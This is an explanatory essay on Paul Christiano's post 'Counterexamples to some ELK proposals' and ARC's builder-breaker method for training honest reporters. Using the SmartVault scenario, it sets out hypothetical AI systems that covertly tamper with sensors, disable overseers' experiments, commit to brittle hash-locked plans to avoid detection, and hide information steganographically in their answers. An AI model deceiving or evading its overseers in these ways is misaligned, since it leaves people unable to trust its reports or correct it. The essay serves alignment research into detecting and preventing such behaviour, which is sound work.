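# Christiano's "Counterexamples to some ELK proposals" and ARC's counterexample-driven research method

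## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the rules of ARC's game

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, published the short post *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* on 31 December 2021. For each of four strategies for getting an AI system to report what it knows, he describes at least one possible situation in which the strategy would fail.

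ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer and its overseers cannot check it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report much longer than Christiano's post. LessWrong's index page for the topic, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, dates the report to 14 December 2021 and ARC's announcement of a prize for new proposals to 3 January 2022. The post appeared between the two. Its vocabulary and standard of proof come from the report.

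### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use a toy scenario in which a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond from thieves. The building has a camera and many other sensors and actuators. An AI operates them because no person could operate them all well.

The AI uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate some of these forecast videos, and the developers train another model to imitate the ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and executes one whose forecast video people should rate highly. A person can follow the simplest sequences step by step, but most are far too complicated, so people can judge them only by the video.

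A video of a diamond on its pedestal looks equally good whether the diamond is there, a thief has swapped it for a fake, or someone has put a picture in front of the lens. A powerful enough search may find a plan that produces the good video using a fake or a picture, and that plan will be rated no lower for it.

More cameras would help, as would cameras that watch the other cameras, but ARC did not want to depend on them. Extra sensors may stop protecting anything once the plans become sophisticated enough, and nobody can say in advance when that will happen. Christiano and colleagues also thought it a bad sign if the owner has to keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI. Two of the strategies in the December post refine the extra-sensor idea.

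The report proposes using what the predictor itself knows. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Its computation must have accounted for the tampering somewhere, or the forecast would have been wrong. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, and people can understand this knowledge because they understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room. If the overseers could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest "no", they could discard the plan without learning how the tampering worked.

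### Two reporters with the same score

The reporter, as ARC calls it, is a second output attached to the predictor that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. Training it is difficult because people cannot reliably answer the questions that matter most.

ARC's baseline strategy is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it also answers honestly in harder scenes. The developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can tell what is happening from the video and the actions, and any tampering is obvious. People answer questions about these scenes, and the reporter learns to match their answers. Christiano and colleagues found this approach plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is happening, and putting that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

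However, two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. ARC wants the direct translator, whose answers match what the predictor has inferred about the world. The other is the human simulator, which gives the answers a human would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions.

Let $a$ be an action sequence, $v$ the video that the predictor forecasts, and $z$ everything the predictor has inferred about the world. The direct translator answers $T(z)$, and the human simulator answers $H(v, a)$. The training labels come from people who saw the video and the actions, so every label is $H(v, a)$. These people are right in the easy scenes used for training, so $T(z) = H(v, a)$ throughout the training data. Both reporters therefore match every label and tie on loss (the measure of error that training reduces).

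The two answers differ when a stronger AI finds a plan that involves tampering no human viewer could notice. Then $T(z)$ is "no, the diamond is gone" and $H(v, a)$ is "yes, it is there". If the reporter is the human simulator, the search favors plans that fool people, just as it did without a reporter.

Human error would make the problem worse, since the human simulator copies mistakes in the labels and the direct translator is penalized for contradicting them. Christiano and colleagues assumed perfect labels because they considered the problem hard enough already. They said it was not obvious whether gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network to reduce its loss, would produce the human simulator or the direct translator, and they considered that uncertainty enough to reject the baseline.

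### A round of the game

Rejecting a strategy because it might fail is the central rule of ARC's method. Christiano and colleagues describe the method as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails. A round has five steps, and the baseline runs through them like this:

1. The builder proposes a strategy: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
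2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. In this one, the predictor and the humans both reason by means of Bayes nets, and their nets differ.
3. The builder says which reporter ought to come out of training in that world: the direct translator, which converts the contents of the predictor's net into the terms of the human one.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that could come out instead: the human simulator, which runs the human's own inference on the video and the actions.
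5. The builder may contest the scenario. This can mean pressing the breaker for details until an inconsistency shows, or arguing that training would find the wanted reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument in the fifth step, the breaker has to come up with another test case; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy. ARC often relaxes this rule and lets the builder first revise the desired reporter, sometimes using ideas from the bad one. The game can end with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes people doubt that ELK is possible.

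The Bayes net in the second step is a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Each variable has a probability distribution given the values of the variables that point to it. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the video, then computes the probabilities of all the others, including those for the rest of the video. If it predicts that a robber will tamper with the camera, that prediction must appear somewhere among the inferred variables.

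The nets let us define an honest answer exactly. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Direct translation is then a simple function that finds the diamond's coordinates and returns whichever of the human's options covers them.

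Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real neural network will reason so tidily. Under the rules this does not help the builder, because a predictor that works by inference in a Bayes net is logically consistent and physically possible, so a worst-case strategy has to handle it. They also give reasons to think the simplification is harmless. A realistic, messy predictor probably does something like Bayesian inference among other things, and it would be odd for a training method to produce honest reporters for messy predictors but dishonest ones for tidy predictors. They had also tried other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them. This last reason is the most persuasive, though it rests on cases that the same few people thought up.

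The breaker can't use just any counterexample either. Christiano and colleagues do not accept a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it answers "banana" to every question. Ordinary regularization, meaning techniques that steer training away from needlessly complicated solutions, would plausibly prevent this. The human simulator does count, because it is a natural solution to the task as the labels define it.

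### What counts as a counterexample

To win, the breaker must argue that the model gave an unambiguously bad answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues divide this argument into three claims.

The model must understand the question. Being able to predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case is enough, because the model can then work out how they use their words. Its answer must also be unambiguously wrong, which usually requires a concrete question and a central example of what the question asks about. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original has plainly committed a robbery, but it is harder to classify what someone has done by replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, so the breaker should avoid cases like the second. Finally, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The best evidence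 of this is that the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen.

The swapped diamond meets all three. A predictor that forecasts the fake on camera by forecasting the swap very likely represents the fact that the diamond has left the room. If it can also predict human sentences containing "diamond" and "still in the room", it understands what the overseers are asking.

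ARC has no formal definition of "knowing" and did not expect one before someone solved the problem. An appendix to the report lists signs of knowledge. One is that a feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions. Together these signs make a strong case that the model knew, but none is necessary, and people must make the final judgment. Christiano and colleagues argued that this was not a serious weakness, because every strategy they knew of failed in clear-cut cases. They added that a strategy whose only failures were debatable would already be major progress. They call this restriction to clear-cut questions "narrow" elicitation. If an AI assembles a strawberry atom by atom, a narrow solution need not settle whether the result is really a strawberry, but it must not answer that someone picked it from a plant.

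Much of the game is played informally. The builder usually begins with a rough idea that could lead to many strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once. The builder fills in details only if that fails, and the added detail tends to make the breaker's job easier. Neither side has to be fully precise as long as it could be if asked. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, expecting that someone could formalize it. When a counterexample is hard to make precise, they take that as a warning that intuition has gone too far.

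The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, as Christiano had acknowledged earlier that year in *My research methodology* (2021). A theorist who suspects that an algorithm will run slowly on a certain kind of graph can, if challenged, write down the entire graph, but nobody can write down an entire world. Christiano thought this difference was real but usually one of degree, because theorists seldom write out the whole graph either, and because the parts of a failure story that matter can often be made quite specific.

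The December post applies these rules unchanged. Christiano writes, "I'm only claiming that these failures are possible", and puts the burden on the builder to show that a given worry is impossible. The post therefore doesn't estimate how likely any of the failures is, though Christiano thought such estimates would be interesting.

### Why a strategy must be cheap

An ELK strategy also loses ARC's game if it isn't competitive with an unaligned benchmark, which is the same system trained with no attempt at alignment. To be competitive, the modified system should need only slightly more computation to train, run in about the same time, and do about as well at its original task. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs.

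The requirement comes from the incentives of the people who build these systems. They could avoid the SmartVault's problem by refusing to build any AI that chooses plans for their predicted results even when people can't understand the plans. But if such AI proves very effective, somebody will have strong reasons to build it, and they won't be dissuaded by the option of an honest version that costs many times as much.

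One of the report's later rounds depends entirely on this point. The builder proposes that AI assistants help people do science faster, until people understand as much as the predictor does and can label even the difficult scenes. Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants are honest and work as intended. Their breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than anything resembling science can. They ask the reader to compare the cost of training a stronger successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with the cost of training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The model that explains could easily be much more expensive to train. If it is, people on a competitive budget will never learn everything the predictor knows, and a reporter that simulates these better-informed people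 will still miss some tampering.

The strategy might survive this objection if resources were unlimited. The builder could also, in principle, reply by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues said they would accept that as a valid move, but they did not see how anyone would make the argument.

### Why ARC aims at the worst case

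ARC adopts these harsh rules mainly because it fears that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability may stop working soon after AI passes that level, before anyone has found a replacement. Methods that depend on AI systems being unable to outsmart people are the clearest example. The failure might be hard to study in advance and come with little warning, and fast progress in AI would make all of this worse. A strategy that works however large the model becomes and whatever it learns would remove the problem.

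The other reason for studying the worst case is that it may be easier to work on than the typical case, even though it is a harder standard to meet. Predicting how a training method will behave in practice requires detailed facts about what neural networks learn, and those come slowly from experiments. To reject a method in the worst case, a researcher needs only one coherent story in which it fails, and the story can take place in a very simple world. Christiano and colleagues thought they could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one. They could also examine problems that the models of 2021 were too weak to exhibit.

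ARC intends the game to stop researchers from fooling themselves, as proof does in theoretical fields and experiment does in empirical ones. It relates the game to a 2015 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on foreseeable difficulties in alignment, but says that it allows stranger counterexamples and does not claim that its method is necessary for aligning powerful AI. Christiano was far from sure that any strategy could pass the test.

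### A failure story that failed

Christiano described the game in *My research methodology* before its roles were named builder and breaker. There it is a routine for one person, who alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The failure he wants to avoid is "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejects an algorithm if any plausible story leads to egregious misalignment, or if the algorithm is uncompetitive.

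The essay's most instructive example concerns imitative generalization, a proposal for helping people understand what a model has learned. Ordinary training searches for whatever model best predicts the data, even if people can't understand it. Imitative generalization searches only among models that a person could understand, perhaps with AI help. It looks for one that the person finds plausible and can use to predict the data well. With such a model, the person might be able to predict the video and also tell whether anyone had hacked the camera.

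Christiano's story against it goes as follows. Suppose that the best model of the world is a simulation at the level of atoms, and that there is an easy way to read the camera's data directly off the simulated atoms. The search scores a candidate model $M$ on something like

$$\log P(M) + \log P(\text{data} \mid M),$$

where the first term is the model's plausibility to the human and the second is how well it predicts. Now add to $M$ an account of which atoms make up people, diamonds and computers. The first term goes down, because a longer list of claims is less probable than a shorter one. The second stays where it was, because the atoms already predicted the video perfectly. The search therefore prefers the model without the account, and the person ends up with flawless forecasts and no idea whether the diamond is in them.

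The story turned out to be impossible. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, so a complete simulation would have to include every atom of that computer. No computer can simulate itself in that much detail. In terms of the later game, the builder had won at the fifth step.

Christiano then found a way to repair the story. The AI would have to reason about some of the world in a rougher, higher-level way, but its rough concepts could still be lower-level than human ones, or simply alien, and the scoring argument would then hold as before. After further thought, he judged that the repaired story could probably happen and went back to looking for a way to improve or replace the algorithm. The essay presents this as its most exotic example, included partly to show how broadly "plausible" can be interpreted. A strange story counts as plausible until it contradicts some clear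 assumption about reality. The researcher should then state that assumption openly, because the algorithm's safety depends on it.

By December the difficulty had become the main obstacle in the ELK report, which calls it ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a model uses to represent the world and those humans use. The builder suggests that people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best. The breaker replies that the best net may have no variables for diamonds or robbers, and that it would then be unclear how someone who adopted it could label anything except the observations.

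## Four proposals for detecting tampering and the counterexamples to them

The strategies in the Alignment Research Center post restate proposals by Davidad (the online name of the researcher David Dalrymple), Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell. Christiano traces them to two hopes. The first is that if an AI tampers with one sensor, people may be able to notice by deploying other sensors or running experiments, perhaps with another AI's help. The second is that covert tampering, which a human overseer cannot notice, resembles visible tampering. For example, both might exploit the same unfamiliar physics or begin with the same steps.

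Christiano allows that both hopes may hold in practice, and he doubts that anyone expected the proposals to survive every counterexample.

### Held-out sensors

Maxwell's simplest idea was to install a second sensor, such as a microphone or a seismograph, on a closed circuit and keep it out of the AI's model of the vault. The developers train the predictor to predict only the camera's footage, but the people who answer questions about each scene also see the second sensor's readings. A thief who has fooled the camera may still shake the floor, and people who see the seismograph's readings will then answer correctly where the camera alone would have misled them.

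Christiano worries that training will produce a better human simulator. The labels now depend on the held-out sensor's readings $w$, so they are $H(v, w, a)$. A reporter can match them by using the predictor's internal state $z$ to estimate the missing readings as $\hat{w}(z)$ and answering $H(v, \hat{w}(z), a)$. Wherever the estimates are good, this reporter fits the labels as well as the direct translator does. The search for plans then favors those that fool both sensors.

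The AI may need little computation to estimate the readings. It might notice the sensor, or work out where it probably is from what it has learned about its owners' past actions. It doesn't have to be right about which sensors exist, because when in doubt it can predict what a sensor would show and imagine a person looking at the result. Maxwell foresaw much of this, and warned in the original proposal that the check fails if the AI's model comes to include the second sensor and the AI has learned to score plans by what a person with every known sensor would think. The risk grows if the developers keep checking the sensor while they adjust the system, just as a test set becomes less useful once researchers tune their models to it.

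Better sensors improve the labels, but they can't guarantee an honest model on their own. Friedl (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training contains no errors. The held-out sensor changes only what the labelers see, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem would not cover a strategy that also examined the model's internal computation.

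Maxwell replied in the comments that the operators control the AI's data, so if all the training data predates the second sensor and leaves out the operators' past actions, the AI is unlikely to plan around that sensor. Maxwell also sketched a way to remove the incentive to fool it, but called the idea half-baked. The developers train a scoring function on the actions, the camera and the second sensor, using scenes staged so that only the second sensor points to the right label. When they later score plans, they always give the function the same recording from the second sensor, in which it picks up nothing of interest, so no plan can raise its score by fooling that sensor. However, a function that has learned to rely on the second sensor over the camera may then miss a theft that the camera shows plainly.

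A later post, *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, proposes hiding the extra sensors from the planner but letting the predictor train on them. It accepts that a good predictor will forecast the hidden readings, and treats a mismatch between those forecasts and the forecasts for the other sensors as evidence that the plan involves tampering. The argument is that the planner gains by fooling the sensors that determine its score, but has no reason to be subtle or to fool the hidden ones. The post acknowledges that the planner might tamper with all the sensors anyway. One reader added that the alarm may work only once, because developers who respond by changing the system until the alarm stops are selecting for systems that don't set it off, and some of those will still tamper.

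### Hypothetical sensors

The next strategy is to predict the readings of sensors that were never installed. In Maxwell's version, the developers choose a sensor's latitude, longitude, height, yaw, pitch and roll at random, install it, record its readings, and repeat. They use these records to train a model, which Christiano calls Predict+, to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People can then ask for the view from hundreds of places without sensors, and a tamperer would have to fake every view. Shah had privately suggested the same strategy to Christiano, along with a counterexample.

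The difficulty is that every description in the training data belongs to a sensor that someone really built. Two ways of making predictions therefore fit the data equally well:

$$P(\text{reading} \mid \text{evidence, this sensor exists})$$

$$P(\text{reading} \mid \text{evidence, someone entered this description})$$

The two readings of the task lead to different predictions when the AI can tell that no such sensor exists. An AI that follows the second reading concludes that something odd is going on with the dataset, and nobody can say what it will predict next. Christiano thinks this may well be the more natural behavior for a predictor that understands the world, since the intended answer requires reasoning about a physical impossibility, which no training question demanded. The first reading isn't safe either, because a predictor that assumes the sensor exists despite strong evidence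 that it doesn't may draw very strange conclusions about everything else.

Maxwell had extended the idea to sensors described in ordinary language, including ones that nobody knows how to make. The most ambitious would measure the probability that the AI's own latent knowledge assigns to the diamond being in the vault. Maxwell wondered whether this only moved the problem elsewhere. Christiano thinks such sensors make the problem worse, because the AI would be certain that no human could have built them.

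In the comments, Maxwell proposed fixing the behavior with doctored data. People would film the empty vault, then mount a microphone on the wall and film the vault again. They would train the model to predict the microphone's recording from the first film, made before the microphone was installed. A model that expects silence from absent microphones would do badly. Maxwell also wanted the model to predict a warning during tampering and normal readings afterwards. To create this data, a robot arm would damage a microphone, and people would replace it with an identical one and splice the two recordings together, with a "tampering active" signal covering the time of the damage. For impossible sensors, people would write the readings themselves. They might show the camera the nine of hearts, lay the card face down, and record that an imaginary x-ray sensor sees the nine of hearts.

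Christiano answered that a model trained this way could learn to predict whatever process generated the data. The x-ray readings come from people who know which card is on the table, so a model that reports what the experimenters know would fit the readings as well as one that reports what is there. Asking what an ideal sensor would show has the same problem as asking what is actually going on.

Maxwell also suggested removing from the model any knowledge that people doctor data or that certain kinds of sensor exist. Christiano considered this a substantive change. In effect, it relies on the model knowing so little about human abilities that it has to assume people might know everything. But he asked how a model could know a lot about human civilization without knowing that people can build microphones. Even if the developers managed to hide the existence of microphones, the model could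 still distinguish them from the sensors that matter most, invisible and untouchable cameras, because only microphones are consistent with everything else it knows about physics and people.

Even if Predict+ works perfectly, it may fail to expose tampering that no sensor could reveal. Christiano imagines an AI that has covertly built an army of tiny machines, which take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes that look the same from outside. If someone cracks an egg, the machines produce the sound of the shell and quickly assemble a yolk. In a less extravagant case, the AI searches for sensors and tampers with any that it finds. It would have tampered with a hypothetical sensor too, so a model that correctly predicts what that sensor would have shown may give the tampered reading and mislead its owners. The problem arises only if the overseers notice nothing suspicious in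 the actions that build the machines, but the builder has to rule out that possibility.

One commenter asked whether such tampering would be bad if people could never tell the difference and kept their sanity. The commenter thought it might be easier to protect people's sanity and hold out some sensors than to solve ELK. By ARC's standard, though, an AI still fails if it reports a diamond where its machines have left a fake, however convincing.

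### Experiments after the fact

People could also investigate after the AI acts. If they believe the diamond is in the room, they can ask another AI for an experiment that would prove them wrong. For example, it might tell them how to build an x-ray machine that shows an empty pedestal.

Kumar had proposed training the vault's AI to supply these experiments through an extra output that amounts to asking "Am I tricking you?" The output earns a high score for an experiment that a person understands and is confident about but gets wrong. If the AI expects to find such an experiment for a given plan, people reject the plan. ARC pointed out in reply that someone who knows far less than the AI will be confidently wrong about many harmless things. For example, most people would expect nothing to happen if they mixed a thousand chemicals, but the AI may know a mixture that produces self-replicating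 proteins. The experiment therefore has to convince people of tampering in particular.

Kumar doubted that any tampering could escape a good enough search for experiments, because a false belief about the world ought to lead to a false expectation somewhere. Christiano's counterexample is a world in which people can no longer make the relevant observation. The AI may have irreversibly tampered with the sensors that record the experiment. Or it may have tampered with the actuators, so that people believe they are running the experiment while something else happens, or incapacitated the people themselves.

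Davidad's proposal shows how completely this defeats experiments. Davidad wanted to measure how far a state $s_M$ in the machine's model lies from a state $s_H$ in the human's model. An adversary chooses actions, both models predict the observations, and the adversary earns points whenever the predictions diverge:

$$d(s_H, s_M) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t D_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the adversary's way of choosing actions, $D_t$ is the divergence between the predictions at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. A machine state far from every human state would count as suspicious. Christiano replied with a state in which the AI has connected the camera and the actuators to a box that simulates the human's model. Every experiment then comes out as the human expects, so the distance is zero and the state looks normal.

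Davidad objected that a predictor in this condition has no latent knowledge left to elicit. Christiano disagreed, because the model had to reason about the tampering to bring it about. The later post *Is ELK enough?* strengthens Davidad's objection. It describes a plan that undetectably tampers with all the sensors and feeds them what they would have shown if the AI had done nothing. The real diamond then has no effect on any reading, so with some reasonable kinds of predictor, even a perfect direct translator would answer "yes" wherever the diamond was. A counterexample requires the model to know the true answer, so ARC's breaker couldn't count this case if the model has really lost track of the diamond, though the owner would be no better off.

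A builder might insist that people run their experiments through the same sensors and actuators that the AI uses, so that it can't disable them without crippling itself. Christiano gives several reasons this may fail. The AI may have built other tools, or copies of itself, and no longer need the originals. It may also doctor a video to show people an innocent scene while hiding the data it needs in details they don't notice. And some AI systems would have reason to tamper even if doing so meant losing their own ability to act.

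The opposite problem is that an experiment can itself do the tampering. An AI asked to find evidence of tampering may propose an experiment that tampers from scratch and so produces the evidence. If it can do this from any state, the evidence doesn't show whether any tampering happened earlier. Kumar agreed that the proposal failed to separate "Was I tricking you?" from "Can I trick you after the fact?" Restricting the experiments to actions simple enough for people to trust would prevent this, but then a human experimenter has to outwit a very powerful manipulator.

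Exposing old tampering may take fewer steps than staging new tampering. If so, people could judge a state by the length of the shortest action sequence that produces alarming evidence, and treat a short one as a bad sign. In Christiano's counterexample, an AI that spends $10N + 100$ steps tampering needs $N$ steps to undo the work and reveal the problem. A simple attempt with $N = 10$ takes 200 steps to carry out and 10 to undo, so the test catches it easily. The shortest alarming sequence from a normal state is a new simple attempt, which takes 200 steps.

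The post then considers 1,100 steps of tampering, which take 100 to undo, and says that this is longer than tampering from scratch. That is a slip, since 100 is less than 200. The argument needs a more patient AI:

| Steps spent tampering | Steps to undo | Score if fresh tampering is still possible | Score if fresh tampering is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
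| 2,100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3,100 | 300 | 200 | 300 |

After 3,100 steps, undoing the work takes 300 steps, more than the 200 a simple attempt takes. Christiano says the tampered state then looks safer than a normal one. This is true only if the earlier tampering has blocked fresh attempts, which the post leaves open. If the AI can still stage a fresh attempt from the tampered state, that attempt is the shortest alarming sequence, and both states score 200. A tie is enough to defeat the test, because people can no longer tell the two states apart.

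### Analogy to visible tampering

If people can't get the evidence once the tampering is complete, they might look for it earlier. A covert plan and a visible one may share their first steps, so if people stop the AI halfway, an experiment could still reveal that something is wrong. More generally, people could look for any recognizable similarity between the two kinds of plan.

The intuition behind this is good, because someone who takes over a camera has to specify what it should show. With a slightly different specification, nearly the same actions would make it show something physically impossible, and anyone could see that the footage was fake. People could then reject the covert plan because it resembles the obvious one, without understanding how either works. Davidad expected this to hold also for an AI that builds a successor to maintain the deception. Until the successor is in charge,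 changing a few actions could make it display bizarre images, so the path to covert tampering should pass through states that people can recognize as dangerous.

Christiano answers that the covert plan may be brittle, so that any small change to it leads to no tampering. His extreme example uses a hash, a short code computed from longer data so that changing the data almost certainly changes the code. The AI first commits to a hash value $x$ for its next 50,000 actions by installing a device that cuts the power to its motors unless those actions produce $x$. A different action at step 34,279, which might otherwise have made the tampering visible, now triggers the device. The AI stops, and people see a disabled robot and a camera that has not been tampered with.

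Davidad had raised hashes as a possible flaw while defending the proposal, but expected they would never work. He argued that if a half-built successor checks its goals against a hash burned into the wall, someone can modify the successor to check the ceiling instead. Christiano's version avoids this objection because the AI commits to its own actions, and the device is already between the AI and its motors when the tampering begins. Christiano told Davidad that he liked the example because it was so clean, and that he believed more realistic ones existed.

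Even with this device, a visible version of the plan is possible. The AI could have changed action 34,279 and committed to the hash of the altered sequence, and the tampering would then have gone ahead visibly. But to find that version, people would have to change two distant steps together in just the right way. Christiano argues more broadly that covert and visible plans may be similar only in an abstract sense that is meaningful to the AI, while the actions themselves look very different to a person. His more realistic case is a chaotic environment in which a change at step 17 subtly alters what the AI can do at step 140. Even if the late actions determine what the camera shows, the early ones have to prepare for them, so a visible version of the plan may differ from the start.

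Apart from brittleness, he also doubted the approach because a capable AI may be able to produce bizarre images from almost any state, including innocent ones. People would then learn very little about a state from knowing that it could lead to such images. In the exchange with Davidad, he said he didn't believe this family of proposals could work in the worst case, but that he was not at all confident.

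Brittle plans could matter even if they are rare. Suppose people recognize most tampering by analogy and discard the plans that involve it. The search then continues among the remaining plans, and the tampering left doesn't resemble anything people have learned to spot.

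## How the counterexamples set the standard for the ELK prize

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, published three days after the December post, made the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples the entry standard for a contest. To win at least $5,000, an entrant had to specify a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. The strategy only had to force the breaker to add something new to the test case, not solve ELK.

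ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break. Smaller prizes would go to promising ideas that ARC had already considered, new counterexamples, and entries that otherwise clarified the problem. ARC reserved the final decision and acknowledged that the rules of the game weren't fully precise, so it invited people to email an outline and ask whether they were on the right track.

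The standard could also rise during the contest. If several entries shared an idea, ARC might describe it in a comment under the announcement, together with a counterexample. Later entries then had to handle the new counterexample as well as the old ones.

ARC also paid for proposals made before the contest: $5,000 to David Dalrymple (Davidad), $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. Three of these awards were below the minimum for new entries. ARC put the counterexamples to these proposals on its list, so nobody could win by submitting the same ideas.

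### Nine features of a hard case

The announcement condenses the counterexamples into nine features that a hard case may have. It describes them in terms of two Bayes nets, one for the predictor and one for humans. The human net contains everything humans understand after AI assistants have helped them as much as the training budget allows.

1. The nets use such different concepts that direct translation between them can be very complex.
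2. The human net is simpler than the predictor's, and the gap can be as large as the breaker likes.
3. The predictor's net is enormous, and a single variable in the human net may depend on a fixed fraction of it, so direct translation takes a vast amount of computation.
4. The human simulator needs far less computation to answer as well as the direct translator does, and the people questioning it can't think of questions that would make its task hard.
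5. The model can sometimes predict what people will believe about a question before it knows the true answer.
6. The predictor's net has a short description, simpler than the human net, in the way that a few physical laws can describe a simulation that is very expensive to run.
7. Some action sequences lead to tampering that the predictor foresees, while people see nothing suspicious.
8. After the tampering, there may be no further actions that reveal it.
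9. Some action sequences that lead to undetectable tampering have no likeness that people can recognize to sequences that lead to detectable tampering, and nobody can turn their early steps into detectable tampering.

The first six features come from the ELK report, and the last three match the December post. The SmartVault story included undetectable tampering from the start, but the post extends it to cases where extra sensors don't help. The eighth feature makes experiments run after the fact ineffective, and the ninth breaks the analogy to visible tampering.

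The earlier features rule out some natural remedies, such as penalizing a reporter for being complicated or slow in the hope that telling the truth is easier than simulating a person. In a world with the first four features, direct translation is both more complicated and slower, so these penalties favor the human simulator. With the fifth feature, a penalty on using the late stages of the predictor's computation can also favor the simulator, because the reporter can sometimes work out what people will believe from an earlier stage than it needs to work out the truth.

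An entry had to work in a world with all nine features at once, or argue that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. If an entry relied on a penalty meant to favor the direct translator, ARC advised the entrant to find at least one concrete case with all nine features and confirm that the penalty worked there.

An exchange in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* shows how the list worked. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for having an internal structure that researchers can easily study, with neurons for familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. Another replied that an existing counterexample covered this, because forcing the AI to use human concepts could make it uncompetitive. The second commenter granted that the suggestion might work in practice if the loss of performance was small, but ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution.

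ARC also suspected that better training data would never be enough. It was most interested in strategies whose loss depended on the model's internal structure as well as its behavior, and it held purely behavioral strategies to a higher standard. Friedl's later theorem on feedback that depends only on behavior supports that suspicion.

### "Get what you train for"

The announcement describes a general move, "get what you train for", that the breaker can use against strategies that the nine features don't obviously defeat. If the builder proposes to train a model with some loss function $L$, the breaker imagines a model that chooses its outputs to minimize $L$. The builder can answer that training wouldn't realistically produce such a model, for example because regularization disfavors it. Otherwise, the strategy has to work even with such a model.

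An entry by Abram Demski proposes testing the reporter with hypotheticals, such as "what if the diamond were gone?" The developers make the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that leads the reporter to say the diamond is gone. They then rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation and ask a person whether the reporter's other answers now make sense together. An honest reporter should pass because its answers depend on the predictor's picture of the world, and changing one part of that picture has sensible effects on the rest.

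ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one fixed part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human looking at the video. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of a hypothetical situation and simulates a human reasoning about it. Writing such a code into the signal is then the smallest change that produces the requested answer, so the developers' procedure selects it, and all the answers that follow sound plausible.

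Demski won a prize, as did many others whose strategies ARC could break. ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody received the advertised $50,000.

Some entrants proposed adding sensors, placing them at random, or making them harder to tamper with. ARC referred them to the December post and said it was generally interested in cases where nobody could prevent the tampering.

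### Rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI

The largest family of prize-winning entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state, because only the direct translator, of the two reporters, gives different answers when different events produce the same video.

The breaker replies with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks a random world that a human would consider consistent with the video and answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary widely but carry no information about where the diamond is. When human simulation takes much less computation than direct translation, so does this reporter. ARC had already listed the counterexample, so even the best of these entries received only honorable mentions.

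Many entrants therefore proposed rewarding useful answers instead of varied ones. The developers train an auxiliary model to do a task using the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the answers help. The task was usually to guess the predictor's internal activations. In other versions, it was to predict future observations, or to tamper with sensors or defend them. The strategy is most plausible if the auxiliary model has limited computing power, because randomly chosen answers may contain information about the predictor that is too hard for it to extract, while honest answers would provide that information in a simple form.

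The breaker then proposes steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent one. The reporter can vary its wording without changing its meaning. If it has 1,024 ways to say that the diamond is safe, its choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, and the auxiliary model can learn to decode them.

The reporter can also send messages through questions whose answers people don't know, since no label punishes it for answering them arbitrarily. Suppose thefts occur in one scene out of a hundred. An honest yes-or-no answer about theft then carries on average only

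$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}.$$

A reporter that uses "yes" and "no" equally often as code symbols can send a full bit with each answer. If the reward depends on how much the auxiliary model learns, the coded answer scores higher than the true one. ARC thought that hidden channels like these were essentially always available, so the breaker wasn't assuming anything substantial. Entries that failed because of such channels received honorable mentions.

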